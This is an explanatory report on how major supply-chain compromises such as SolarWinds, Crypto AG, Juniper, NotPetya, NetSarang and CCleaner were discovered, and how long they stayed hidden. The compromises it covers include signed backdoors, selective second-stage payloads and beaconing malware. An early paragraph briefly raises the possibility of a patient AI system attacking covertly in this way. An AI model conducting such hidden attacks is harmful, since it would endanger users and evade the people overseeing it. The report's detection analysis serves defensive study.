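# How major supply-chain compromises were discovered and how long they stayed hidden

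## What counts as discovery, and how dwell time is counted

A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victims through a product, update or component they trust. The attacker breaks into or tricks the supplier, a company or open-source project, which then delivers the malicious code to its own customers. In the best-known case, which became known in December 2020, attackers had planted a backdoor (hidden code that gives the attacker access later) in Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received it as an ordinary update, according to *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026).

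A supply-chain attack is useful to a spy only while nobody recognises it. Much of the history of these compromises is therefore about what first looked wrong, who followed it up, and how long that took. That history also bears on a newer worry, whether defenders would notice a patient AI system that attacked in this way. To compare cases, we need to define "discovery" and choose the day to count from, and both depend on how software gets from the people who write it to the people who run it.

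### How software reaches its users

Programmers write source code, the human-readable form of a program, and keep it in a repository, which records every change. A build system, usually an automated server, combines the source code with components that other people wrote and produces a file that computers can run. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, cite an estimate by the company Synopsys that open-source components make up about 80% of the code in a typical codebase.

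The supplier then signs the finished file (explained below) and publishes it. A commercial supplier puts it on an update server, which customers' installed copies check for new versions. An open-source project more often uploads it to a package registry, a public collection such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python), from which developers install components with a single command. Copies may then pass through mirrors, companies' internal caches and, for networks cut off from the internet, removable disks.

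An attacker can enter at any of these points. The table takes its examples from *Supply chain threats*, which gives a known example for each link in the chain. It is part of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework of security requirements for software producers. The table's last column assumes that the supplier signs after the build and that the customer checks the signature, though many customers do not.

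| Point of entry | Example | Does the supplier's signature still verify? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | PHP: an attacker took over the project's own code server and inserted two malicious changes | Yes. The supplier signs whatever it builds from its source |
| Components | event-stream: an attacker published a malicious version of a harmless component without changing its visible source code | Yes, for every product that takes the component in |
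| Build | SolarWinds: an implant on the build platform added the malicious code during each build | Yes |
| Publication | Codecov: an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place from which users download | No, unless the attacker also has the signing key |
| Distribution | A researcher ran mirrors of several popular registries, which could have served malicious packages | No, with the same exception |
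| The user's choice | Browserify: an attacker uploaded a malicious package under a similar name | Any signature is the attacker's own |

Supply-chain compromises can also affect hardware. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, includes system images infected at the factory, counterfeit products sold to legitimate distributors, and intercepted shipments. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021) reports that in 2012, researchers at a large software company found malware on 20 percent of the devices they tested. Somebody had installed it after the computers left the factory, so the manufacturer might never have found it by searching its own systems.

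### Why a valid signature does not give the attack away

To sign a release, the supplier computes a digest of the file, a short string that changes if the file changes, and signs the digest with a private key that only the supplier should hold. A certification authority, an organisation that confirms identities, can issue a certificate linking the matching public key to the supplier's name. The customer's computer recomputes the digest, checks it against the signature with the public key, and can refuse the file if they don't match.

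*Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), written for the US standards institute NIST, explains that a successful signature check proves who controlled the code when it was signed and that nobody has modified it since. The check doesn't show what the code does. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) points out that signing doesn't even guarantee that code is free of ordinary bugs.

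An attacker who gets in before the signing step doesn't need to forge a signature or steal a key, because the supplier's own system signs the malicious release like any other. Cooper and colleagues list "signing of unauthorized or malicious code" among the threats to a signing system, next to theft of the key. This happened at SolarWinds. The signature was genuine and the update came through the normal channel, so a check at installation would not have rejected it. The signature can also help the attacker later, because a customer who investigates a strange program and finds a trusted company's valid signature on it has a reason to stop looking.

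Signing protects against tampering further down the supply chain. Kalu and Davis argue that it remains necessary because a registry's own safeguards no longer protect a file once it is copied to mirrors and caches. Registries have also failed, as in 2013, when attackers broke into RubyGems.org, the registry for the Ruby language, and its operators had to rebuild the service and verify its packages.

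A newer safeguard is provenance, a signed record of which source code and build system produced a file. According to the SLSA framework, provenance would have exposed the false Codecov upload, and SLSA's stricter levels make a SolarWinds-style attack on the build harder. These measures don't protect against a malicious change that the supplier's own people or procedures approve. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a detailed working draft, says the framework's controls cannot directly stop a malicious producer and do not yet address reviewers who approve a cleverly disguised change. For these cases, the draft relies on trust in the producer and the hope that a project with many engaged users will catch bad code sooner.

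Detection then depends largely on what the program does after installation. MITRE suggests watching for three signs: software that arrives from an unusual source or with a mismatched signature; an installer that writes files to unexpected places; and a first run that loads unsigned modules, starts unfamiliar processes or contacts new internet addresses. Compromising the build removes the first sign, and a careful attacker can make the others hard to notice. Many attackers send the malicious release to everyone but deliver further malware, called a second stage, only to victims they select, so most customers have very little to notice. The SolarWinds attackers selected victims this way, used legitimate passwords and accounts, and kept their malware footprint light, which CISA said made them very hard to detect.

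### Three answers to one question

Suppose an attacker breaks into a supplier's network on 1 January of a non-leap year. On 1 April the supplier unknowingly ships its first malicious release, the first version of its product that contains the attacker's code. On 10 June one customer's security software raises an alarm about the program, but the customer's staff close the ticket because the product is properly signed and comes from a supplier they know. On 20 July somebody works out that the supplier's own release contains the attacker's code.

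The dwell time, from the start of the compromise to its discovery, was 200 days, counted from the break-in. The exposure time, during which customers could install the attacker's code, was 110 days, counted from the first malicious release. The recognition gap, from the first recorded alarm until someone identified the supplier's product as the cause, was 40 days. All three are correct measures of how long the compromise stayed hidden, but a comparison between two cases means little unless both use the same one.

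The differences between the figures divide the compromise into three stages. For the first 90 days, only the supplier could have found the intruder, because customers had nothing to find yet. For the next 70 days, customers had the malicious code, but nobody had recorded anything wrong. In the last 40 days, someone had recorded evidence, but nobody had understood it. More vigilant customers could have shortened only the last two stages.

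"Dwell time" causes the most confusion of the three terms, because the security industry usually counts it from a different starting point. The trade publication SecurityWeek describes it as the number of days an attacker is present in the victim's environment before detection, and the victim is whichever organisation called in the investigators. If a customer installed the invented supplier's update on 1 June and learned of the attack on 20 July, such statistics would record a dwell time of 49 days, although the whole operation had lasted 200 days.

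The most quoted dwell-time figures come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for its 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. The median for 2015 was 146 days, so detection has improved a great deal. But these medians cover all kinds of intrusions, including ransomware, where attackers often reveal the break-in themselves by demanding money. For espionage alone, the median was 122 days. Espionage is the closer comparison for a patient supply-chain attack, but its median also includes only intrusions that were eventually found.

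All of these measures also depend on records that may no longer exist. Mandiant reports that intrusions using a stealthy backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, while organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days. In a typical case of this kind, the logs from roughly the first 300 days are gone by the time anyone looks, quite possibly including the evidence of when and how the attackers got in. A published start date is often the earliest trace that investigators could still find, so the dwell time calculated from it is a minimum.

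A package's age can also overstate its exposure time. A package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service was on PyPI from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times, according to *CHASE* (2026). Its exposure time was more than three and a half years if it was malicious from its first version. Some packages become malicious only in a later update, so a package's age gives an upper limit on its exposure time.

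The recognition gap usually becomes visible only afterwards. In the invented case, nobody knew on 10 June that the alarm mattered. It became "the first alarm" after the customer read about the attack in July and made a look-back search, a search of old records for traces of an attack whose signs are now known. Another customer's search might turn up an alarm from May, which would lengthen the gap. Customers who keep no old records can't make this search, so any earlier alarms they had are not counted.

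### The four steps to discovery

The three measures give the length of the delay without its cause. To find the cause it helps to split discovery into four steps, each of which can fail separately:

1. Something abnormal happens.
2. Someone or something records it.
3. Someone pursues it.
4. The pursuit leads back to the supplier.

The attacker has the most control over the first step. Malicious code that sleeps for weeks, runs on few machines and imitates the supplier's normal traffic may produce nothing abnormal for most customers.

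Whether abnormal activity is recorded depends on where it happens. Many organisations run endpoint detection, software that watches how programs behave on individual machines. It generally cannot run on routers, VPN appliances and other devices at the edge of a network, or on many of the systems that host virtual machines. Such devices also have very little storage, so investigators often find few traces on them even when they know where to look (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Some intruders also wipe logs.

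The third step depends on someone paying attention to the alarm. Investigating an alarm takes time, most alarms are false, and one about a known supplier's product is easy to dismiss. Mandiant urges security teams to treat routine, low-impact malware alerts as high-priority signs of a more serious attack to come, which suggests that teams often don't.

Tracing a compromise to the supplier is hard because each customer sees only its own network, where an anomaly could have many local explanations, such as a stolen password, a misconfigured server, or an employee's mistake. The supplier becomes the obvious suspect when several unrelated customers have the same anomaly and only the product in common. Someone has to be able to compare those customers or analyze the product itself.

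In the invented case the first two steps took 70 days from the malicious release, and the last two took 40.

### The ways in which cases come to light

Across all intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the organisation itself first found the evidence 52% of the time, an outsider told it 34% of the time, and the attacker did so in the remaining 14%. Supply-chain compromises call for a finer division, because the person who notices may be neither the supplier nor a victim. Six modes of discovery account for most of the cases in the record:

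- A leak. An insider, a stolen document or a journalist reveals the operation. Nobody needs to have noticed a technical trace.
- Telemetry, the records that security software sends from customers' machines to its maker. An antivirus company can see the same signed program misbehaving at many unrelated customers, which is the comparison that no single customer can make.
- A user, who notices a warning, a slow program or a file whose checksum (a published digest) does not match, and who asks why.
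- A victim's investigation. An organisation that is already examining a break-in works backwards until it arrives at the supplier's product.
- Registry scanning. Programs inspect packages as developers publish them. In a 37-day trial that *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes, a detector examined 91,949 packages from PyPI and caught 2.48 malicious ones a day on average, at the price of about two false alarms a day.
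- The attacker's own use of the access. A ransom demand or mass destruction ends the secrecy at once. In 2017 Russian hackers spread the NotPetya malware through Ukrainian tax software, and it disrupted shipping, finance and healthcare around the world.

Defenders can rely on some of these kinds of discovery much more than others. A scanner inspects its packages every day, whoever is on duty, though it can miss what it was not built to recognise. A leak needs a person willing to talk, and a curious user needs free time and a fault in the attacker's work big enough to notice. For each case, then, we should ask not only how many days the compromise stayed hidden but also whether someone else would have found it soon afterwards if that person had been busy or that fault had been absent, and if not, how much of the discovery was luck.

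## Subversions revealed by leaks, insiders and journalists

Some of the longest-hidden compromises came to light because a document leaked, a former employee talked, or the supplier finally read its own code, not because a scanner, an antivirus company or an alert user found them. Some stayed hidden even though there was evidence of them. Customers of the Swiss company Crypto AG repeatedly noticed technical signs of the compromise, and an insider correctly named the culprits more than forty years before the public saw proof.

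### Crypto AG

Crypto AG sold governments cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only a recipient with the right key can read them. Its Swedish founder, Boris Hagelin, had moved his business from Sweden to Switzerland, partly to escape Swedish export restrictions. In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company, each taking half the shares. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that they signed the agreement in Munich. According to the National Security Archive (2020), a research institute in Washington, Hagelin had met the American codebreaker William Friedman in 1951, which reportedly led to an informal understanding about control of the company's devices.

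*Operation RUBICON*, an account on the Crypto Museum website by Paul Reuvers and Marc Simons, who advised the journalists who broke the story, provides much of the technical detail. Many of Crypto AG's machines used encryption algorithms that American or German codebreakers had designed or altered so that they could read the messages. The owners at first let NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland buy secure versions, but later excluded Spain, Greece, Italy and Turkey. By 1977 the US National Security Agency (NSA) was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted, compared with an estimated 29% or less without Crypto AG.

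Nobody had to break into this supplier, because its owners were the attackers, so signatures and seals could not have helped.

Some of Crypto AG's customers found the weaknesses themselves. In 1974 Austria and Yugoslavia discovered one that German codebreakers had put into a high-volume encryption device. By 1976 Italy and Egypt had found that the algorithm in another model was weak, and they demanded an explanation. Heinz Wagner, the chief executive, took the machines back and had them fitted with an improved algorithm, which the NSA could still break with more computing power. In 1978 Yugoslav officials showed two company employees their own method for breaking the high-volume device. The Argentine navy found a flaw in the company's main product line in June 1979 and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires, where he offered a repair that the NSA had designed.

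Argentina had better grounds for suspicion after the Falklands War of 1982, when it discovered that American and British intelligence had broken its communications. Kjell Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician who worked for the company and knew its secret, told the Argentines that the eavesdroppers had broken only their old analogue voice scramblers and that the digital machines were safe. This was a bluff, but Argentina kept buying the company's equipment.

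A cipher can be weak for innocent reasons. Designers make mistakes, and codebreaking improves, so an algorithm that looked strong when a customer bought it may be weak ten years later. Each time, the company gave a plausible answer and then fixed the fault, as an honest supplier would. Customers also had little reason to share what they knew. According to Crypto Museum, the Argentines wanted to use the 1979 flaw against neighbouring countries and asked the company not to tell those countries about it.

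The company's engineers were better placed to see a pattern, because they designed strong algorithms and managers told them to use clearly weaker ones from outside. Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, fixed several weak products for customers, including a voice encryptor that the Syrian army used. Wagner fired him in March 1977 against the advice of the NSA, which feared what a disgruntled former employee might reveal.

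That year the company's former head of research and development told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned Crypto AG and that it built weaknesses into machines for export on their orders. Both claims were correct. According to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, the police consulted the army's signals office, which recommended in April 1979 that they obtain a suspect machine from abroad and analyse it. It took until 1982 to get one from a neighbouring country. The machine's circuitry didn't match its manual, which was suspicious, but the signals office concluded in 1983 that it could neither prove nor finally refute the allegation. The GPDel found no record of how the police responded.

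The second investigation began after Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, returned to Switzerland in January 1993 from nine months in an Iranian prison, where his captors had accused him of spying. Crypto AG dismissed him that spring, and the press took up his story. In 1994 the police questioned him again, along with 20 other current and former employees and directors. Only two people could describe alleged tampering, and the rest had only heard rumours of it. When the police tried to find out who owned the company, they could trace it only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital. Hagelin had set up the Liechtenstein structure in the early 1950s to reduce his taxes, using shares that didn't identify their owner. The police closed their inquiry in May 1995 without identifying the owner. That December the *Baltimore Sun* published a long investigation alleging that the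 NSA had rigged the machines, but its reporters did not have the documents that would have proved who owned the company.

Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had already learned in autumn 1993 that American and German agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. Instead of exposing this, the service began collecting the technical details it needed to read those machines' traffic itself. When the police asked, it told them it had no indication that foreign intelligence agencies were behind the company. The GPDel concluded that the service had put its own intelligence gathering and its relations with the Americans ahead of a criminal investigation, a choice it had no authority to make.

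The proof came from the attackers' own account of the operation. Some time after 2000, the American agencies wrote an internal history with help from German representatives, and the German side received a copy around 2005. Journalists at the *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television obtained that copy, along with German papers, and published their findings in February 2020 after investigating for more than two years. Switzerland's current intelligence service gave the GPDel the history, which is nearly a hundred pages long. The committee accepted it as authentic, although it found errors in passages about Switzerland. It could also check the history against Swiss intelligence files in a converted wartime bunker. The committee said it was lucky that these files had survived, since Swiss agencies had destroyed many other records.

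The Crypto AG operation stayed hidden for 49 years and eight months after the purchase. The recognition gap was about 46 years if counted from 1974, when Austria and Yugoslavia found the weakness in their machines, and longer if any customer had noticed something earlier. A customer could show that a machine was weak, and a former manager could allege that somebody had weakened it on purpose, but only papers from inside the operation could connect the weakness to the company's owners. The GPDel believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, partly because they could check the equipment and sometimes influence its design.

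### Network equipment opened in transit

The NSA also compromised products from suppliers it did not control. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (June 2010), an article in an internal NSA newsletter, describes how the agency and its partners intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network equipment on their way to surveillance targets and diverted them to a secret location. Staff there implanted a beacon (a hidden component or program that later contacts the agency), repackaged the equipment and sent it on. The article, written by a manager, describes such operations as some of the most productive in the NSA's hacking unit.

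In one example, the equipment was going to Syria's state telecommunications company, and the NSA's beacon made contact only after several months. The NSA then found that the equipment also carried traffic for the mobile phone network, which it had never penetrated, and began collecting records of who called whom and where they were.

The practice came to light through documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, rather than through the Syrian company or the equipment's manufacturer. *Der Spiegel* published the first evidence of the interceptions in December 2013, and in May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald released the 2010 newsletter article with photographs of staff opening packages. Network Computing's *NSA Allegedly Installs Backdoors On US Network Devices* (2014) quotes Greenwald as saying that the agency put a factory seal back on the devices, so a customer who inspected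 the packaging would have seen nothing wrong. The practice stayed secret for at least three and a half years after the newsletter article, and it was already routine when the article appeared.

The leak revealed a method but did not identify most of its victims. According to The Desk's *Cisco slams NSA for intercepting packages en route to customers* (2014), the photographs showed agents tampering with a router made by the American company Cisco, which protested. In *Customer Recommendations*, however, Cisco concluded that the documents contained no information about specific Cisco products. A customer abroad could learn from the news only that the NSA might have intercepted its router.

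### Juniper's altered code

Juniper Networks, another American maker of network equipment, discovered its compromise itself. In *Important Juniper Security Announcement*, Worrall (2015) told customers on 17 December 2015 that a recent internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of the company's NetScreen devices. These devices work as firewalls and run virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted connections between an organisation's sites.

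One alteration let an attacker log in as an administrator, and the other let anyone who could intercept VPN traffic decrypt it. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, dates the first affected version to September 2012 for the decryption flaw and April 2014 for the administrator backdoor, which gives exposure times of about 39 and 20 months.

The decryption flaw is especially hard for a customer to detect because an attacker who has already intercepted the traffic can decrypt it without touching the device. The firewall works normally, with no strange process or connection to record. No earlier alarm is on record, so the recognition gap can't be measured. Finding the flaw required reading the source code, and of the organisations involved, Juniper was the one that had the code and was responsible for checking it.

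Juniper did not explain what had prompted the review. Reporters asked whether the announcement could have come sooner. Tom's Hardware's *Juniper Finds Backdoor In NetScreen Firewalls, Possibly Already Exposed By NSA Whistleblower* noted that *Der Spiegel* had published an NSA catalogue in 2013 listing a tool called FEEDTROUGH, which the agency had used on many target devices. If the tool and the unauthorized code were the same, Juniper had waited two years to follow up a public warning. The company replied by repeating its announcement. The administrator backdoor can't simply be the catalogued tool, because the first version containing it came out after *Der Spiegel* published the catalogue. The decryption flaw is old enough to match, but its age alone doesn't connect it to the NSA.

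A supplier that reads its own code can thus find a compromise that no customer could see. Juniper deserves more credit if its review was routine, and therefore repeatable, than if it followed a tip or a chance observation, which would involve more luck.

### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had arranged for factories to add a tiny chip to server motherboards sold by the American company Supermicro. The chip supposedly gave the operatives access to the servers, and the magazine said Apple and Amazon were among the buyers that had found it. The reporters relied mainly on anonymous sources, including current and former American officials.

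Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro hired outside investigators, who reported finding no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its account and published another article about Supermicro in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced a board with the chip on it.

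The denials alone do not settle the matter. Swiss intelligence denied knowing about Crypto AG while it was using the company's weak machines, and the NSA's interceptions show that tampering with hardware on its way to a customer is practical. But Apple and Amazon were the supposed victims, and as publicly traded companies they could face legal consequences for misleading investors about a serious breach. The fact that such tampering is practical also does not show that it happened in a particular case.

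The Supermicro story differs from the other cases because it gave outsiders no comparable evidence to check. The GPDel could compare the Crypto AG history with Swiss files. The Snowden leak included photographs and the NSA's own account of its method. Outside specialists could take the ScreenOS software apart, and the backdoor's password was public within days of Juniper's announcement. The Supermicro story's central claim is about a physical object that someone could photograph, X-ray or hand to an independent laboratory, but without such evidence it remains an allegation. Anonymous testimony may be correct and can justify an investigation, but readers cannot tell whether the sources misunderstood what they had heard.

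### The exploding pagers in Lebanon

The attacker itself revealed the last of these operations. On 17 September 2024 pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese political party and armed group, exploded across Lebanon, and hand-held radios exploded the next day. The blasts killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. Israel had arranged for Hezbollah to buy devices with explosives hidden inside. Two months after the attacks, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the pager attack.

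Hezbollah may have been close to discovering the sabotage. Soon after the explosions, anonymous officials told reporters that Israel had planned to save the pagers for the start of a full-scale war, but set them off early because it feared that Hezbollah members had become suspicious of them. If this is accurate, the attack came within days of the first known suspicion. The account is one-sided, though, and Hezbollah might have been further from discovering the sabotage than Israel feared.

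When a customer complained, Crypto AG's owners could repair the machine and keep listening. The explosives in Hezbollah's pagers, by contrast, would have become useless once the group opened one and understood what it had found. An attacker in that position has a strong reason to act at the first sign of suspicion, so a customer who starts asking questions may have very little time to find the answer.

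## 2017 to 2019: hijacked updates found by antivirus companies

Between April and August 2017, attackers distributed malicious releases through three makers of ordinary software: a Ukrainian accounting program, a set of server management tools, and a free utility for cleaning up Windows computers. Security companies worked out how each attack had happened, and their reports date most of the steps, but they were less often the first to notice a problem. In the accounting case, the attackers revealed the compromise themselves, as happened with the pagers in Lebanon.

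### M.E.Doc and NotPetya

M.E.Doc is an accounting program that companies use to deal with Ukraine's tax systems. About 80% of Ukrainian businesses had it, according to *The MeDoc Connection* (2017) by Cisco's security research group, Talos. On 27 June 2017, the malware now called NotPetya began encrypting computers in Ukraine and at foreign companies that did business there. Ukraine's cyber police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine alone. The malware demanded $300 in bitcoin, but its creators had made data recovery very unlikely. They intended to cause damage, according to *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) by the Slovak antivirus company ESET.

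Cisco Talos named M.E.Doc's update system as the probable source on the same day. Some early reports blamed email, probably because several of the first infected machines also had unrelated malware that had come by email. Using telemetry from many customers' machines, Cisco Talos concluded that every NotPetya installation had come through M.E.Doc's updater.

On 4 July ESET reported that the attackers had put a backdoor into one of the program's own modules, and that at least three updates had carried it, on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The exposure time, counted to the day of the attack, was therefore 74 days. However, four updates between 24 April and 10 May and seven between 17 May and 21 June were clean. A customer who installed every update promptly would have had the malicious module for about 17 of the 74 days, and inspecting the current version on any other day would not have found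 it.

These gaps may also have limited an earlier attack. On 18 May the attackers used the backdoor to push out different ransomware, which infected few machines. ESET suggests that the attackers did not expect the clean update of 17 May, and that most customers had already installed it. If that ransomware counts as the first alarm, the recognition gap was 40 days. A bigger outbreak in May would probably have led investigators to M.E.Doc before NotPetya.

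The backdoor was hard for customers to notice. It ran inside the function that checks for new versions and contacted only M.E.Doc's real update server. It hid what it collected, including email passwords, in cookies, the small pieces of data that accompany a web request. A customer watching its network would have seen an accounting program requesting updates from its maker, although the requests came every two minutes. The backdoor also collected the official registration number of each organisation whose accounts were on the machine, so the attackers could tell which organisations they had reached.

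At the supplier, someone had stolen an administrator's password and set the update server to forward its traffic to an outside machine. Cisco Talos found error messages from that forwarding between 9:11 and 12:31 UTC on 27 June. In Cisco's telemetry, no organisation became infected outside those hours. The logs contain the same activity on 22 June, but M.E.Doc had no logs left for April or May. The investigators also found a web shell, a hidden page that lets an attacker control a server, dated 31 May. That is almost seven weeks after the first malicious release, so it can't mark the break-in, and the dwell time from the break-in is unknown.

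No one is on record as finding the backdoor before the attackers used it for destruction. They gave up access to most of the country's businesses by using it that way, and Cisco Talos judged with moderate confidence that they would not have done so unless they had something similar or could easily get it. A group that only wanted to read its victims' files could have stayed hidden. ESET ended its analysis by asking how long the backdoor had been in use and what else had come through it.

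### NetSarang and the lookups every eight hours

NetSarang sells server management software used by hundreds of large companies. In July 2017, security staff at a financial institution noticed suspicious DNS requests from a system that processed transactions. DNS translates site names into numerical addresses. The staff reported the requests to Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company that was their employer's partner. Kaspersky's *ShadowPad* (2017) describes how the company traced the requests to NetSarang's software and learned that NetSarang had never intended the software to make them.

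Kaspersky's technical report, *Popular server management software hit in supply chain attack* (2017), locates the malicious code in a shared library compiled on 13 July. The library carried NetSarang's valid signature, and its March version did not contain the code. NetSarang released the affected versions of five products on 18 July. Cybersecurity Help's *Backdoor in NetSarang software* dates Kaspersky's discovery to 4 August, an exposure time of 17 days. The recognition gap must have been shorter, because the financial firm can't have noticed anything before the release.

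Every eight hours, an infected machine sent its name, its user's name and its network's name in a request to a domain, which changed each month. If the attackers found the machine interesting, their server sent back a key that decrypted the rest of the backdoor. Without the key, an analyst would have seen unreadable data. Kaspersky could confirm that the attackers had activated the backdoor at only one company, in Hong Kong. The attackers had already registered domains for every month through December, so they expected to continue for at least five months.

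The check-in messages exposed the operation. Every infected machine had to send them so that the attackers could learn which customers they had reached and decide which machines were worth attacking. Three odd lookups a day are easy to miss on an office computer that visits hundreds of sites, but they stand out more on a system that only processes payments and normally contacts few other machines. Kaspersky's reports mention no other customer that questioned the lookups, so the quick discovery seems to have depended on a single firm that recorded its DNS traffic and had staff who questioned it.

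Kaspersky had a commercial reason to present the case as a success for monitoring products. In its announcement, it credited the client's staff with noticing the requests, but in a later review of the quarter's malware it wrote that "we discovered" them. It also advised large companies to buy "advanced solutions" for network monitoring, which it sells, and claimed that NetSarang's quick response had most likely prevented hundreds of data thefts. That number seems to be based on how many customers had the software. The attackers are known to have chosen one of those customers, and nobody knows how many more they wanted. The parts of the account that others could check, such as the altered library, are firmer, and NetSarang itself confirmed that it had shipped a backdoor.

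### CCleaner and the alarms that stayed with the customers

The Czech antivirus maker Avast bought Piriform, the maker of the Windows cleanup program CCleaner, on 18 July 2017. On 15 August, Piriform released CCleaner 5.33 with a backdoor. Help Net Security's *A clearer picture of the CCleaner backdoor incident* dates the malicious version of a companion product, CCleaner Cloud, to 24 August.

The first alarm came on 20 August, five days after the first release. That day and the next, security software from the company Morphisec blocked CCleaner installations at several customers, the first of them in Singapore, because CCleaner was unpacking hidden code and loading it directly into memory. Morphisec (2017) began to investigate only on 11 September, when some of those customers shared their logs, and it told Avast the next morning.

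Cisco found the same file independently on 13 September, when a new detection product it was testing at customers' sites flagged the CCleaner installer (Cisco Talos, 2017). The file had a valid signature and came from the genuine download server. Cisco's message reached Avast on 14 September, two days after Morphisec's.

The exposure time was thus 28 days and the recognition gap 23 days. Morphisec's software had blocked the program, so customers had little reason to ask what it was. If the logs had gone straight to Morphisec and somebody had read them, the attack might have lasted a week.

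Two reports so close together suggest that this discovery depended less on one person's curiosity than the NetSarang one did. Avast believed that Morphisec had also told Cisco, which would make the reports a single discovery, but Morphisec and Cisco later amended their posts to say that they had found the problem in separate cases. On 12 September Piriform also released a clean version, 5.34, so new downloads of the backdoor would have stopped that day even without the discovery. But the free edition did not update itself, so many users would have kept the malicious version.

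Avast published its first detailed account, *Update to the CCleaner 5.33.6162 Security Incident* (2017), within days of the public announcement. It put the number of affected users at 2.27 million, said that no harm had come to them, and advised them simply to install the latest version. It also said that no security company had detected the malicious version for four weeks, although Morphisec's software had already blocked it in August. The account was meant both to inform users and to defend Avast, which had just bought the supplier, and two of its main conclusions turned out to be wrong.

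Avast's first error concerned the second stage, the further malware that the attackers could send to infected machines. About 30% of CCleaner's users also ran Avast's security software, and Avast saw no sign of a second stage in the data from those machines. Cisco Talos then obtained an archive of files from the attackers' server. Its database covered four days in September, when more than 700,000 machines contacted the server and 20 received a second stage. The server also held a list of technology companies to attack, including Cisco. Cisco Talos advised affected users to restore their machines from backups or rebuild them, and warned that companies often play down an incident they don't yet fully understand.

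The database covered such a short period because it had crashed on 10 September, probably when the server's disk filled up. The attackers had copied the older data to a second server before rebuilding it, and Avast found that copy with help from American law enforcement. Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* (2017) reports that 1,646,536 computers had contacted the server since 18 August and that 40 had received the second stage. SecurityWeek had earlier reported Avast's view that hundreds might have received it. A nearly complete count was possible only because of the attackers' backup, and about 40 hours of data are still missing.

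Avast also revised the date of the break-in. It had first suggested 3 July, the date on a certificate the attackers used, which would make the dwell time 71 days. Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018) described malware that had been on Piriform's computers since March. Avast's *Recent findings from CCleaner APT investigation reveal that attackers entered the Piriform* (2018) then dated the break-in to 11 March, when somebody logged in to a developer's unattended computer at 5 a.m. local time through TeamViewer, a remote-control program, with the correct password. Counted from that login, the dwell time was 185 days.

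In April the attackers had installed ShadowPad, the backdoor platform from the NetSarang case, on four Piriform computers, including a build server, where it recorded what people typed. It had been there for four months when Kaspersky announced its discovery of ShadowPad at NetSarang on 15 August, the day Piriform released the malicious version. The attackers had customised Piriform's copy, so the detection Kaspersky published for NetSarang's files might not have worked on it. Avast had not found it when buying Piriform, and later urged buyers to examine a company's security as well as its finances.

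### How telemetry exposes a signed release

The table compares the three cases. For M.E.Doc, the day of recognition is the day of the NotPetya attack, although ESET did not describe the backdoor until a week later.

| | M.E.Doc | NetSarang | CCleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First malicious release | 14 April 2017 | 18 July 2017 | 15 August 2017 |
| First recorded alarm | 18 May, if the earlier ransomware counts | July | 20 August |
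| Recognition | 27 June | 4 August | 12 September |
| Exposure time | 74 days | 17 days | 28 days |
| Exposed | Most Ukrainian businesses | Users of five products | 2.27 million users |
| Known to have been attacked further | Over 2,000 companies in Ukraine | One company in Hong Kong | 40 computers |

A security company with telemetry from millions of machines can compare versions of the same program as well as unrelated customers. If a program starts behaving differently on every updated machine on the day of an update, but not on machines with the old version, the change came with the update.

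If the CCleaner backdoor couldn't reach its main server, it looked up a substitute domain, whose name it calculated from the month and year. The attackers had never registered these domains, so only infected machines would normally look them up. When Cisco Talos searched the records of Cisco's DNS service, it found almost no requests for the July name, a sharp rise for the August name after the malicious release, and a switch to the September name on 1 September. The pattern is clear to anyone who knows the names, but it had been in the records for weeks and nobody investigated it until a product test in September led Cisco to look.

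Ordinary antivirus scanning did worse, because much of it recognises files already identified as malicious. When Cisco Talos published its report on CCleaner, one of 64 antivirus engines detected the file. *Comparing MEDoc backdoors in 176, 186, and 189 updates* (NioGuard, 2017) found that 34 of 60 engines detected M.E.Doc's June update on 5 July, but that was the day after ESET's report. Morphisec's and Cisco's products caught CCleaner earlier because they watched for suspicious behaviour, although behaviour is harder to judge than a known file.

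### Why a few targets leave little evidence

The CCleaner attackers sent their second-stage malware to about one in 57,000 of the people exposed. Dark Reading's *CCleaner Malware Targeted Tech Giants Cisco, Google, Microsoft* quotes Craig Williams of Cisco Talos as saying they used a "giant net" to catch a tiny fraction of the machines in it.

This selection matters most when the attackers choose few targets. Suppose a security company's software runs on a share *c* of the exposed machines, and the attackers send the second stage to *k* machines regardless of which security software those machines run. The chance that the company has data from at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*. Avast's share was about 30%, so the chance is more than 99.9999% with 40 targets, 83% with five, and 30% with one, the number confirmed for NetSarang.

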